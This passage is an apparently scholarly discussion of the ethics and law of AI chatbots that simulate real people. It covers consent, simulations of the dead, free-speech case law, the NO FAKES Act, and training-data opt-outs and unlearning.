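A later proposal, co-written by Nyholm, gives consent a less central place. It came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025). The version that Hurshman and colleagues published in July 2026 sets out a two-tier framework based on harm and proportionality. Four values support it: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each depends on whether the simulation is for medicine, education, memorials or entertainment.

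Suppose doctors simulate an unconscious man from his old messages to help them guess whether he would want a risky operation. He can't consent, so the five conditions don't settle the matter. A framework based on harm and proportionality could let the doctors go ahead, since they are trying to find out what he would want and few people need to see the result. A comedy app that used the same messages would be much harder to justify.

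Weighing harms is flexible, but it would give little importance to any claim Ruth has, because Tom did her no harm that evening. It also leaves the decision to whoever does the weighing, whereas consent gives people a decision that others must respect.

"Information permission" is narrower than consent in one respect. On its plain meaning, it covers the use of information, so someone could have permission to use every document in an archive even if the target never agreed to be simulated. As Young writes, "Permission to know is not permission to instantiate." Anyone may read Ruth's columns, so if information were all that mattered, she would have nothing left to refuse. But information permission can also require more than the target's consent, because records about one person often describe other people too.

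### Whose agreement counts

Suppose a woman wants a simulation of herself built from ten years of messages with her brother, and he objects. She can agree to be simulated, and he has no veto over that. But her own messages contain private details about him, because she asks about his drinking and consoles him over his divorce. Deleting his messages wouldn't remove these details. He told her about them in confidence, so he has a claim over how she uses them that her consent can't waive. She should probably leave out the messages that mention them, even if the simulation then sounds a little less like her.

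The brother could use the same archive to simulate her, and then only her agreement would be enough. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells a similar case from the philosopher Paula Sweeney, in which John makes a chatbot of his ex-partner Abigail so that he can carry on their relationship. Sweeney thinks that John has, in a sense, trapped Abigail in a relationship she wanted to end, and that this is intuitively a form of harassment. This seems right if Abigail knows what he is doing. If she never finds out, "harassment" is too strong a word, and her better complaint is that he used her private messages.

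Young children can't give informed consent, so parents normally decide for them. Parents have this authority for the child's benefit, so it could cover cloning the voice of a girl who is losing her speech, but it would hardly cover making a chatbot of her to entertain relatives. The authority should also expire when the child grows up. A simulation of a girl at twelve could embarrass her at twenty-five, and by then she should be able to end an arrangement her parents made for her.

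People sometimes treat fame as a kind of consent. By running for office, Congressman Beyer accepted that voters would question and mock him. But he had declined the October debate, so it would be odd to say he had agreed to let DonBot attend in his place. Any justification for DonBot therefore has to come from the voters' interest.

It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. Kozlovski and Makhortykh recall that OpenAI asked Scarlett Johansson in 2024 for permission to clone her voice for ChatGPT. She declined, and then many listeners thought a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded uncannily like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. If so, Johansson's refusal couldn't stop that actress from using her own natural voice, though it could still count against a company that chose the voice for the resemblance.

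### Pressure and second thoughts

Consent means little if the person couldn't refuse. But people who need money often have to accept work they would rather not do, and their agreement still counts if the employer has a good reason for requiring that work. A hospital can require a nurse to write up her notes at the end of a shift because patients' safety depends on it. But she can do her job without being simulated, so if the hospital makes her agree to a simulation to keep that job, her agreement is mostly a sign that she needs the work.

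Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being simulated, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery. Dennett's case suggests otherwise, because he knew who was building the chatbot and what it was for, and he set the terms. An agreement to be a slave is void largely because the person gives up the power to refuse anything later. A perpetual, irrevocable license to simulate someone has a little of the same defect. The right to withdraw is therefore especially valuable to people who had the least bargaining power when they agreed.

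The influencer Caryn Marjorie had a chatbot of herself, CarynAI, that charged fans up to $1 a minute. Kozlovski reports that one user spent thousands of dollars on it and said it helped him manage post-traumatic stress disorder. Kozlovski asks whether Marjorie could withdraw the chatbot from the market after users had become attached to it.

She should be able to withdraw her consent. The user's distress would be a good reason to give him notice, and perhaps to close the service gradually, but he can't make her continue, just as a fan who depends on a singer's concerts can't stop the singer from retiring. If she had promised a company several years of CarynAI, she might owe it money. Withdrawing consent can end a service that a company controls, but it can't recall copies that other people have made.

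It is harder to know what to do when someone loses the ability to decide. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, imagine a "PremorbidBot" that simulates a living person with dementia as they were before the illness. The family might find it comforting, but they might also come to prefer it to the patient, or act on a simulated request to "end suffering" that the patient has never made.

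Manevich and Haber want consent from the patient (or a valid surrogate) and from the family member who will use the simulation. They doubt that consent given years earlier always remains valid, since the patient may not have foreseen what the technology could do. They therefore want consent to be reassessed periodically.

Even valid earlier consent permits the simulation but doesn't oblige anyone to run it. If the patient is upset to hear her old voice from the next room, her family can turn the simulation off without betraying the person she was when she agreed to it.

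### The dead

Jennifer Crecente was a high school senior in Texas when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Eighteen years later, her father, Drew, learned from a Google alert that someone had made a chatbot with her name and yearbook photo on Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that it had already been used in at least 69 chats. Its profile described her as an expert in journalism, apparently a confusion with her uncle Brian, who had founded a video game news site.

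Drew Crecente asked the company to remove the chatbot, keep the data on who had made it and prevent anyone from making another, but he got an automated reply. His brother Brian complained to his almost 31,000 followers on X, and within two hours the company announced that it had removed the chatbot for breaking its rules on impersonation. Drew said he was angry on behalf of families who don't have a journalist for a brother. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the mother later found chatbots of her son on the same site.

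The Crecente chatbot barely simulated Jennifer, since it seems to have had almost no information about her. It still clearly injured her father. Whether Jennifer had a claim too is less certain, because she had died and could not feel hurt or embarrassed.

One reason to think so is that people care about what happens after they die, and not only because of how it will feel to others. Dakota Digital Academy published an argument that a chatbot of a dead person can be bad for that person because it damages goals and values they held while alive. On this view, the interest belongs to the living person, and events after their death can defeat it. This explains why the team that promised to delete Dennett's replica still owed it to him to delete it after he died, even if keeping it would have hurt nobody.

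Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for people will reject this. They can still favor rules that require respecting the wishes of the dead, because such rules reassure living people that others will respect their wishes after they die. But then the duty to delete Dennett's replica isn't a duty to Dennett.

Danaher and Nyholm think that people probably keep some interest after death in how others use their identity, and that this interest weakens with time. They compare it to copyright, which typically lasts for about 70 years after an author's death, and suggest that anyone may simulate a person once a similar period has passed. The comparison supports having a time limit more than it supports setting it at 70 years, since copyright mainly protects income. A better reason for the interest to fade is that the people who knew the dead person die too, and it becomes harder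 to tell what the person would have wanted.

Relatives often have to speak for the dead, and they also have their own claim not to discover that a stranger has made a chatbot of their daughter. They are usually the best judges of what the dead person would have wanted, but they can abuse that position. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what should happen if a family uses a simulation to promote a political cause that the dead person opposed. The family's consent shouldn't count in that case, because it is supposed to stand in for the dead person's.

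Consent to being recorded doesn't settle the matter either. The Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter recorded answers for *Dimensions in Testimony*, a system that plays whichever clip best fits a visitor's question. The system doesn't simulate him, because he said everything visitors hear. Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss adding generative AI, which could answer questions that no survivor was ever asked. We can't assume that someone who recorded testimony in the 1990s agreed to that, and many survivors are no longer alive to ask.

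Sometimes the target's consent isn't what matters. Kozlovski asked a chatbot simulating Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about the Holocaust. It called the Holocaust a tragedy and said it was committed to preventing another. This is troubling because it falsifies history and insults Himmler's victims, not because he never agreed to it.

The living may also need to consent to receiving a simulation. In Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, the researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska describes an imaginary father who secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a chatbot of himself. After his funeral, his children start getting messages inviting them to talk to it. They should be able to decline even though he consented to the simulation.

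### What people want for themselves

Some people want a simulation of themselves. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, made one for his family in 2024. According to Kozlovski, he supplied voice recordings and 150 stories about his life. The Hastings Center notes that people who commission their own simulation can leave out their secrets and present themselves at their best. This may make the simulation less accurate, but most people who write memoirs are selective too. A ban on all simulations would have stopped Bommer from leaving his family something he thought they would value.

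Most people seem to feel differently. Neuroscience News reports on a survey of attitudes to "digital resurrection" by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki. In the survey, 58% of respondents found it socially acceptable if the dead person had consented, compared with 3% if the person had refused, and 59% opposed being digitally resurrected themselves. Iwasaki concludes that the law should forbid digital resurrection unless the person agreed to it while alive. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* quotes him as saying that this might be one way to protect the rights of the dead.

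The survey can't show what anyone owes the dead, but it is good evidence for choosing a default, because many people will die without having said anything about simulations and most of them would probably have refused. The alternative is to allow simulations unless the person put a "do not bot me" clause in their will, which Kozlovski says some have proposed. That would protect people with good lawyers but few others. The results apply less directly to the living, who can be asked. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who studies personalized language models, says in Sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that people should always get consent before making one. He adds that the law doesn't stop anyone from making one without consent, which is too sweeping, given Chinese personality rights and European data protection law.

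### Testing a simulation without consent

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) wanted to know whether models could imitate users of X realistically enough to test changes to social networks. They collected posts by American and German legislators and replies from ordinary users, including 17.8 million replies in English. They then filtered the data, kept the most active users, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on the result.

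To measure realism, the researchers compared the model's output with what the users had written. One measure was BLEU, which scores how far two texts share the same words and phrases, with 1 for a perfect match. On English replies, the model scored 0.019 with only examples in its prompt and 0.239 after fine-tuning. On German replies, its score rose only from 0.005 to 0.021. The model was tiny by current standards, so a newer one might need less training to do as well, but researchers would still need real replies to test that.

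The users hadn't agreed to any of this. Münker and colleagues considered using invented people instead, and explain why they didn't:

1. A simulation supports conclusions about real users only if someone has shown that it is realistic.
2. Showing this means comparing it with what real individuals wrote.
3. Invented people have written nothing to compare it with.
4. If researchers use real data to prove that their invented people are realistic, they end up with close copies of real users again.

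They decided not to publish the data or the models, only statistics that reveal nothing about individuals. They admit that this makes their results harder for others to replicate. (Elsewhere the paper promises to release the data after acceptance.)

The last step is the weakest, because a thousand invented users could argue, reply and lose their tempers about as often as real users do without any of them matching a real person. That may be enough to test how a change in ranking affects the tone of a debate, but showing that a model can predict a particular person's reply does require that person's data.

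Researchers can get a person's consent before using her data. The participants in Park and colleagues' interview study knowingly answered the questions that researchers used to check the simulations of them. But asking permission takes time and money, and it isn't realistic to ask everyone who wrote the 17.8 million replies. It also leaves out people who refuse, and they may differ from volunteers in ways that affect how well a model can imitate them. Accuracy figures from volunteers are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model would simulate someone who refused.

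## Free expression, fiction and research

Biographers often write without their subjects' permission, and satirists would have to make kinder jokes if they needed it. If simulating people is just a new way of portraying them, requiring their consent would give them a power over chatbots that nobody should have over books and films. The argument goes like this:

1. Portraying real people is central to satire, biography, fiction and criticism.
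2. If people could veto portrayals of themselves, they would suppress much of this work.
3. A simulation is a new form of portrayal.
4. So people should have no general veto over simulations of themselves.

The first two premises are sound. *Realistic Docudramas Don't Violate California Publicity Rights* (Ochoa, 2018) calls dramas about real people a Hollywood staple and mentions *The People v. O.J. Simpson*. If the people portrayed could veto such dramas, those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. It is hard to imagine Simpson, his lawyers and the prosecutors all approving the same script.

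But the conclusion only rules out a general veto. People could still have a claim against being simulated that other considerations can outweigh. A prime minister, for example, might have a claim that satire outweighs almost every time. People could also have a veto over particular kinds of simulation, such as sexual ones.

### Whether a simulation is a portrayal

The third premise is true of some simulations and false of others. Simulations produce new sentences in the first person and respond to whoever is talking to them, but they can still be portrayals. A comedian who plays the president and takes questions from the audience does both of these things and is still portraying the president.

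But a portrayal shows something about the person portrayed, and many simulations don't. An employer who tries out salary offers on a simulation of a job applicant isn't showing anyone what the applicant is like. A man who asks a virtual Martin Seligman how to save his marriage wants the help he would want from Seligman himself, so he is using the chatbot as a substitute for Seligman rather than as a portrayal of him.

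Freedom to study people doesn't include freedom to use the results in any way. Free expression protects inquiry as well as publication, so someone could argue that it covers the employer, who is learning about the applicant much as a biographer works out what a person would have said or accepted. But a biographer's conclusions reach readers, who can dispute them, while the employer uses its conclusions to pay the applicant less.

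The same chatbot can also be a portrayal for one user and a substitute for another. A psychology student, for example, might question the virtual Seligman to understand his ideas better. The argument therefore protects some uses of simulations, but not simulation in general.

### The cannonball, the Stooges and the quarterbacks

American courts face a similar problem when someone uses the right of publicity against an expressive work. A television station broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire human cannonball act after he had asked its reporter not to film him. Zacchini sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. It held that the First Amendment's protection of speech allowed the station to report on the act but didn't entitle it to broadcast the whole act without his consent.

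A chatbot doesn't rebroadcast anyone's act, so a later test from California matters more. The artist Gary Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the state's supreme court asked whether the Stooges' likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". Under its test, the First Amendment protects a work if the artist has transformed the likeness into something that is mainly the artist's own expression. The court also considered whether the work's value came mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skillful, was a literal likeness. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

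In 2013, two federal appeals courts applied this test to Electronic Arts' college football games. The games included unnamed players with the same jersey numbers and much the same build as Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, and Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State. Electronic Arts pointed out that the games contained a lot of original work and that users could alter the players. Each court ruled against the company by two votes to one. The games showed Hart and Keller doing what they were known for in the setting where they had done it, and realism was a large part of the games' appeal.

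A chatbot that people value for closely resembling its target would probably fail this test. A virtual Seligman who gives advice about happiness is doing what Seligman is known for. The developer's skill wouldn't help any more than Saderup's did, and the user's freedom to steer the conversation resembles the freedom to alter a quarterback. A developer who turned Seligman into a very different character would have a much better defense. The test therefore gives developers a reason to make simulations less accurate, which would do little for a target who objects to misrepresentation.

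*De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018) shows that realism isn't always a problem. FX made a miniseries about the feud between the actresses Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played their friend Olivia de Havilland. De Havilland, who was 101 when the appeals court ruled, had not given permission. According to Justia's *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), she objected to an invented interview and to a scene in which her character called her sister a "bitch", when her actual phrase had been "dragon lady".

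TMCA's *De Havilland vs. Feud* reports that the trial court thought *Feud*'s portrayal of Olivia de Havilland was too realistic to be transformative. The appeals court reversed that decision and said that people portrayed in expressive works have no right to "control, dictate, approve, disapprove, or veto" the portrayal (quoted in Tushnet, 2018, *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*). Rothman (2018), in *First Amendment Protects Use of Olivia de Havilland in FEUD Docudrama*, notes that the court was speaking of ordinary people as well as famous ones. De Havilland argued in her *Petition for Writ* (2018) to the US Supreme Court that a docudrama shouldn't have absolute protection for statements its makers know to be false, but the Court declined to hear the case.

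Tushnet asks how sketch artists and video game designers fit into this. The appeals court answered partly that the miniseries would pass the transformative test anyway, because its value came mainly from its writers, director and actors. De Havilland's character appeared for less than 17 of its 392 minutes. On this reasoning, a play with one scene featuring a simulated Seligman would pass the test, but an app offering only a simulated Seligman would not.

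The cases make more sense if the courts were trying to distinguish works people buy for an author's view of someone from works they buy for the person depicted. That distinction is reasonable, and it excludes from protection most chatbots that act as substitutes for the people they simulate. But it doesn't help a private person whose simulation nobody is selling.

### Novels about real people in Germany

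German courts have had to deal with such people because personality rights in Germany don't depend on sales. Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* (1936) follows an actor who makes his career by cooperating with the Nazis and closely resembles Gustaf Gründgens, who had been married to Mann's sister. After Gründgens died, his adopted son sued a publisher, and the courts banned the book. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court split three to three, which left the ban in place. The judges who supported the ban thought Mann had attributed invented and degrading behavior to a man readers could still recognize. Erwin Stein, one of the other three, argued that a court should judge a novel as art and not check it against the facts. Another publisher released the book in 1981, and nobody stopped it.

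The same court set out a more precise rule in 2007, in a case about Maxim Biller's novel *Esra*. Biller's former girlfriend and her mother had recognized themselves in two of the characters. The court presumed that a novel is fiction, even if readers can tell who inspired it. But it held that the intrusion on a real person's rights is more serious the more closely a character matches them, and that the author has to fictionalize more the more the book deals with intimate matters.

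The girlfriend won because the novel described her sex life and her daughter's serious illness in a way that readers might take as true. The girlfriend's mother had a weaker claim, although the book portrayed her harshly. The court held that she had to show that the novel invited readers to believe the damaging parts, not just that she was recognizable and looked bad.

A chatbot of an ex-girlfriend would have great difficulty meeting the *Esra* standard. Novelists can change their characters' jobs, illnesses and families and still have a novel, but the man who builds this chatbot wants it to answer as she would, so each change that protected her would make it less useful to him. He also can't easily rely on the presumption of fiction, because he treats the answers as a guide to the truth. But Biller had published a book, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover a chatbot that its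 maker never shows to anyone.

The German rule suits simulation better than the American test because it depends on how intimate the material is. A close imitation of Seligman's views on gratitude reveals little about his private life, so it would need less fictionalization than an equally close imitation of his marriage. The rule's disadvantage is its uncertainty, since three of the eight judges in *Esra* dissented and a novelist can hardly know in advance how much fictionalization will be enough.

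### Whose speech a chatbot's output is

All these cases concerned works with human authors. If nobody wrote the sentences a simulation produces, it is less clear that banning them would restrict anyone's speech. Before Megan Garcia found chatbots of her dead son on Character.AI, she had sued the site's owner over his death. He was 14 and had become attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment blocked her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output.

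In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida accepted part of this argument. She held that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once relied on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company also had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It had compared the chatbots to video game characters, which courts protect, without explaining how they were alike. Games communicate ideas through plot and dialogue, and Conway wanted to know why "words strung together by an LLM" did so too.

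Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts with a certain message carries out its owner's choice. If the owner instead tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that a person has chosen what to exclude. Conway thought the chatbots were more like the second example and said she was "not prepared to hold" that their output was speech at that stage.

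The parties settled in January 2026, before any final ruling, and a preliminary ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling is mistaken. FIRE, a free speech organization, supported an immediate appeal, and its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that the First Amendment must protect AI output like expression made with any other tool. Garcia's lawyers relied on an older case about Blackie, a talking cat. National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the joke by the court in that case that Blackie could "clearly speak for himself", so his owners had no need to assert any right to free speech he might have.

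FIRE's comparison with tools works well when someone uses a model to say something. A satirist might tell a model to play the prime minister as a coward, then adjust the instructions until the joke works. The satirist is expressing something without writing each line, much like a director who gives improvising actors a premise. The comparison with tools works less well for a company that lets users create millions of characters and doesn't know what they will say. Even then, the user who wrote a character may be expressing something, and other users may have an interest in hearing it.

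Deciding that a model's output is speech doesn't defeat the target's claim. The news broadcast of Zacchini's act and the novel *Esra* were both plainly expression, and the people who objected to them still won. But if output weren't speech, a government could ban satirical chatbots of its own leaders without having to justify the ban under the First Amendment. That is a good reason to treat most output as speech and weigh the target's claim against the speaker's.

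### The speech exclusions in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act tries to settle much of that competition in advance. Its progress has stalled at least once since it left committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz single-handedly blocked it on September 30. The amended text from the U.S. Senate would let people use a digital replica without permission in these cases:

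- genuine news, public affairs or sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, including partly fictionalized ones, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest"
- fleeting or negligible uses
- relevant advertisements for any of these works

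None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Nonprofit libraries and archives would be exempt, as would accredited nonprofit colleges and schools acting without any commercial purpose. A label could help a documentary maker avoid creating a false impression, but it isn't a defense in itself.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has campaigned against the bill. EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) accepts that deceptive replicas can cause harm, but says that many other replicas are protected speech. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) warns of a property right in people's "look, voice, and general style". Including "general style" overstates the bill, which covers only voice and visual likeness.

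EFF is more persuasive about how platforms would respond to takedown notices. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, objects that the bill doesn't protect a platform's judgment about whether something is satire. The text supports him. A platform would owe only actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed that something wasn't a replica, but the bill has no such rule for a platform that makes a reasonable mistake about whether a replica is satire. The highest penalties, which Mullin also warns about, apply only to platforms that make no good-faith effort to comply. But even the $25,000 minimum for other platforms is far more than one piece of satire is likely to earn them.

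Supporters think these fears are exaggerated. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Fact Check* (2026), which responds to EFF's criticism of the 2025 version, calls the warnings about censorship speculation. It points to the exclusions and the penalties for false notices, and says that many people have no recourse under current state laws when AI copies their likenesses. The 2026 version raised the minimum penalty for a false notice from $5,000 to $25,000 and treats a failure to consider the exclusions in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation.

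Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) objected that people whose work a platform had removed would have to go to court to get it back. The sponsors responded with a new version of the bill that lets them send a counter-notice. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, presents this change as better protection for free speech. But the Cato Institute points out that they must sign the counter-notice before a notary, and that the platform may still refuse to restore the work. Even if the platform restores a topical joke, the joke may no longer be relevant by then.

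Penalties for false notices deter liars, but not the many politicians who sincerely believe that satire about them is unfair. The Cato Institute reports that Senator Peter Welch defended the bill as a way to stop an AI ad attacking Becca Balint, a congresswoman from his state, because the ad "was not satire". The ad might still count as criticism, but under the bill a court would have to decide whether the criticism was genuine and in the public interest, neither of which the First Amendment normally requires critics to show.

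The bill would be better if it excluded any use that the First Amendment protects, whether or not the use is on its list of exclusions. It already has a clause like this for some music in films. Platforms would still have the same incentive to remove too much, but a satirist who got to court wouldn't have to fit the joke into a listed category.

### A prime minister and a neighbor

Suppose a satirist publishes a clearly labelled simulation of the prime minister that clones her voice and portrays her as a coward. She may find it insulting and think it misrepresents her, but it makes a point about how she governs, and voters can judge whether that point is fair. If satirists needed her permission, she would refuse it to those whose jokes hurt her most, so her claim against being simulated should give way. Her claim would be much stronger if the satirist used the cloned voice to phone voters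 and give them the wrong election date, because that would deceive them about what she had said.

Suppose a man builds a companion chatbot of the woman next door from her posts in a neighborhood group and his memories of their conversations. It tells him about its day and says it has missed him. Free expression gives him little reason to override whatever claim she has, because the chatbot doesn't tell anyone anything about her. He is still free to imagine her saying these things, and he could claim a novelist's freedom if he wrote a short story about a lonely man and his neighbor and disguised her well enough.

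A useful test is whether an invented person would serve the purpose equally well. An invented prime minister can satirize the real one only if the audience recognizes whom she represents. But a man who simulates his neighbor for company could get it just as well from an invented companion, and if he insists on the neighbor, he is insisting on what she objects to. The test isn't conclusive, since plenty of good political fiction uses invented leaders, but it shows how much a speaker would lose by leaving the real person out.

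Under the NO FAKES Act, the satirist would have to rely on an exclusion and could lose the chatbot to a takedown notice at any time. The bill would not affect the neighbor as long as he kept his chatbot private.

### A historian and an advice service

Seligman became known for his research on learned helplessness, the passivity that people and animals can develop when nothing they do makes a difference. He began promoting the study of happiness decades later, in 1998. Suppose a historian wants to know whether the later ideas were implicit in the earlier work. She simulates the younger Seligman, asks him about happiness, and publishes his answers beside the passages in his papers that seem to support them.

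The historian would need a model trained only on text from before 1998, because a general chatbot has learned about Seligman's later career and might simply repeat it. Even then, the model's answers would be suggestions to check against the documents, not evidence of what he thought. But she shouldn't need his permission. If historians needed consent from living subjects, readers would mostly get the histories those subjects liked. Seligman can reply in print if he thinks she is wrong.

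A company that uses the same model to sell advice from "Martin Seligman" has a much weaker case than the historian, but not because it makes money. Her book may sell well too, and the *De Havilland* court said that the First Amendment doesn't require authors to give their work away. Her case also shouldn't depend on whether she works at a university. The NO FAKES exemption for colleges would cover her only while she had no commercial purpose, so if she gave the simulation Seligman's voice and wrote for an ordinary publisher, she would have to rely on the exclusion for scholarship or biography.

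The historian needs Seligman because he is her subject, but the company could sell the same advice from an invented counselor and would lose only the authority of his name, which it could have asked him to license. If the company also published a serious study of how his ideas had changed, that study would deserve the same protection as the historian's work, but the advice service still wouldn't.

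## What a claim would require of model training

The historian and the advice service both need a model that has learned a lot about Martin Seligman. A claim against that learning would let him stop them both, and any student who only wants a summary of his theories. If his claim begins only when someone sets out to imitate him, developers can train general models as they do now, and the dispute is about what people build with them.

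### Whether a claim can reach training

The best argument for extending the claim to training is that acting at any later stage may be too late. A man who runs a chatbot of his ex-girlfriend on his own computer won't tell her about it, and no regulator is watching him. Once a company has published its model's weights, it can't recall them or control what people do with them.

Changing the training data removes what a model has learned about a particular person, but not its general skill at continuing in a voice from a sample. A model's latent capacity to imitate Seligman depends partly on each. The ex-boyfriend needs only the general skill, because he can paste his ex-girlfriend's messages into a prompt. A developer could remove that skill only by making the model worse at fiction, dialogue and editing, so her claim would limit what everyone else could do with the model.

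Removing what a model has learned would do more for well-known people, but it would also make the model less truthful:

1. To answer questions about real people truthfully, a model must have learned about them.
2. What a model has learned about how Seligman thinks is also much of what it needs to imitate him.
3. So a developer can't remove the capacity to imitate him without making the model less truthful about him.

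The first premise isn't quite right, because a model with web access could look him up. But it could also use those pages to imitate him, so web access doesn't help much. The second premise is truer of his views than of his voice. A developer could leave out his books and keep what other people wrote about him. The model would probably lose some of his phrasing and still be able to summarize his theories, which it would have learned from his admirers and critics. That may not help him if he objects to being misrepresented.

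A model can also harm someone it has learned little about. ChatGPT presumably had little information about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian it falsely described as a murderer.

So a claim against being simulated is a poor reason to restrict general training. It is a stronger reason to restrict a developer from gathering material to imitate particular people, because that developer has singled them out from the start.

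### Millions of small contributions

A general model learns a little from each of millions of writers, and one could argue that each of them has a claim. The small size of each contribution is no defense, since a bank that takes one cent from each of ten million accounts wrongs all its customers, even if none of them would miss the money.

The cent belonged to the customer, but what a model learns from the Utrecht nurse's gardening posts is mostly how people write Dutch and when to prune roses, which it could have learned from others. She may object that the developer copied her posts, or think it should pay the people whose writing it uses. These may be good complaints, but they aren't about being simulated.

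Some people in the training data may still have a claim, since a model may well be able to imitate Stephen King on request. Perhaps only people whom a model can imitate recognizably have one, which would leave out most contributors, at least for now. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to write next, and the models struggled to match the person's style.

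This rule is awkward because the people whom models can imitate from training alone are mostly public figures, whom the public has the most reason to ask about. The claim against training would be strongest where removing information does the most damage to truthfulness. The group of people with a claim would also grow as models improved, and a developer could find out who belonged to it only after training. It would include people who contributed nothing to the training data, such as a politician whom a model learned to imitate entirely from reports of her speeches.

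It makes more sense to treat contributors and targets separately. Contributors may have a claim to be asked or paid for their text, even if a model can't imitate them. Targets have a claim against whoever sets out to imitate them, whether or not they wrote any of the training data. So the large number of contributors isn't a problem for the claim against simulation, because anyone who builds a simulation has picked out a particular person.

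### Leaving people out

A developer might still want to protect people who ask for it, and the most thorough way is to exclude their data before training. The developer searches the training text for passages by or about the person, deletes them, and trains the model on the rest, so the deleted passages never affect the weights. But as with the filter OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant, the search can miss what other people have written about the person, and models already trained stay as they are.

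An opt-out register would let people ask every developer at once to exclude text about them from training. Developers would check the register before each training run. Matching entries to text would be difficult. If the register holds only names, a developer has to delete passages about everyone who shares a name with someone on it. If it also holds addresses, employers and old usernames, it becomes a valuable file on people who especially want privacy. Website owners can already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away, but the people written about on a site don't control that file.

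An opt-out also helps only people who know about it, as Grammarly's did. For published text, an opt-out is probably still the most one can ask of a general developer, which can't write to millions of authors. Leaked emails and private chats should be excluded by default, because their authors never offered them to the public and shouldn't have to find a register to keep them out of training.

Developers can instead remove names and keep the text. Software looks for each name and replaces it with a placeholder, so the model can learn from the nurse's advice about roses without connecting it to her. Her style stays in the text, along with any details that identify her, such as her street and job. The software also makes mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models miss names when the context is ambiguous. And a developer can't do this for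 everyone, because a model trained on text without names wouldn't learn who wrote *Hamlet*.

### What a model associates with an ordinary name

A developer would have to find out what a finished model contains about the nurse before removing any of it. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) gave 303 people in the EU a tool to test what a model associated with their names. Participants entered their full names, chose three of 50 features, such as eye color or occupation, and gave the true answers. The tool then prompted GPT-4o to complete fragments such as "Jane Doe's occupation is pa". Some fragments contained the first two letters of the true answer, and others contained random letters. The tool ranked the completions by how often and how confidently the model produced them.

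Participants judged 45% of the top guesses correct. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender 94% of the time and about sexual orientation more than 80% of the time. But it correctly guessed only two of 30 occupations, and none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers. The letters from the true answers may have raised these scores somewhat.

The model was right about 61% of the facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the others, so some of its answers may have come from training data about the participants. But many were probably inferences from their names. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for people who thought it didn't. It was no higher for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although a rare name should be easier to connect with one person's data.

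If a model infers from a woman's Portuguese surname that she speaks Portuguese, deleting her data won't stop it, because the inference doesn't depend on that data. Of the participants, 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them, though they considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation. Newer models may hold more about ordinary people than GPT-4o did, but a guess at someone's eye color and native language provides very little information for imitating that person.

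### Unlearning a person

The simplest way to make a trained model unlearn something is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective. The developer collects text about the person and adjusts the model's weights to make that text less probable. Most methods also train the model on other text at the same time, to limit the damage to its other abilities.

Unlearning damages other knowledge because there are many ways to make an answer less probable. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a model that unlearned that the capital of France is Paris also unlearned that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the damage was greatest for the knowledge closest to what the researchers had removed.

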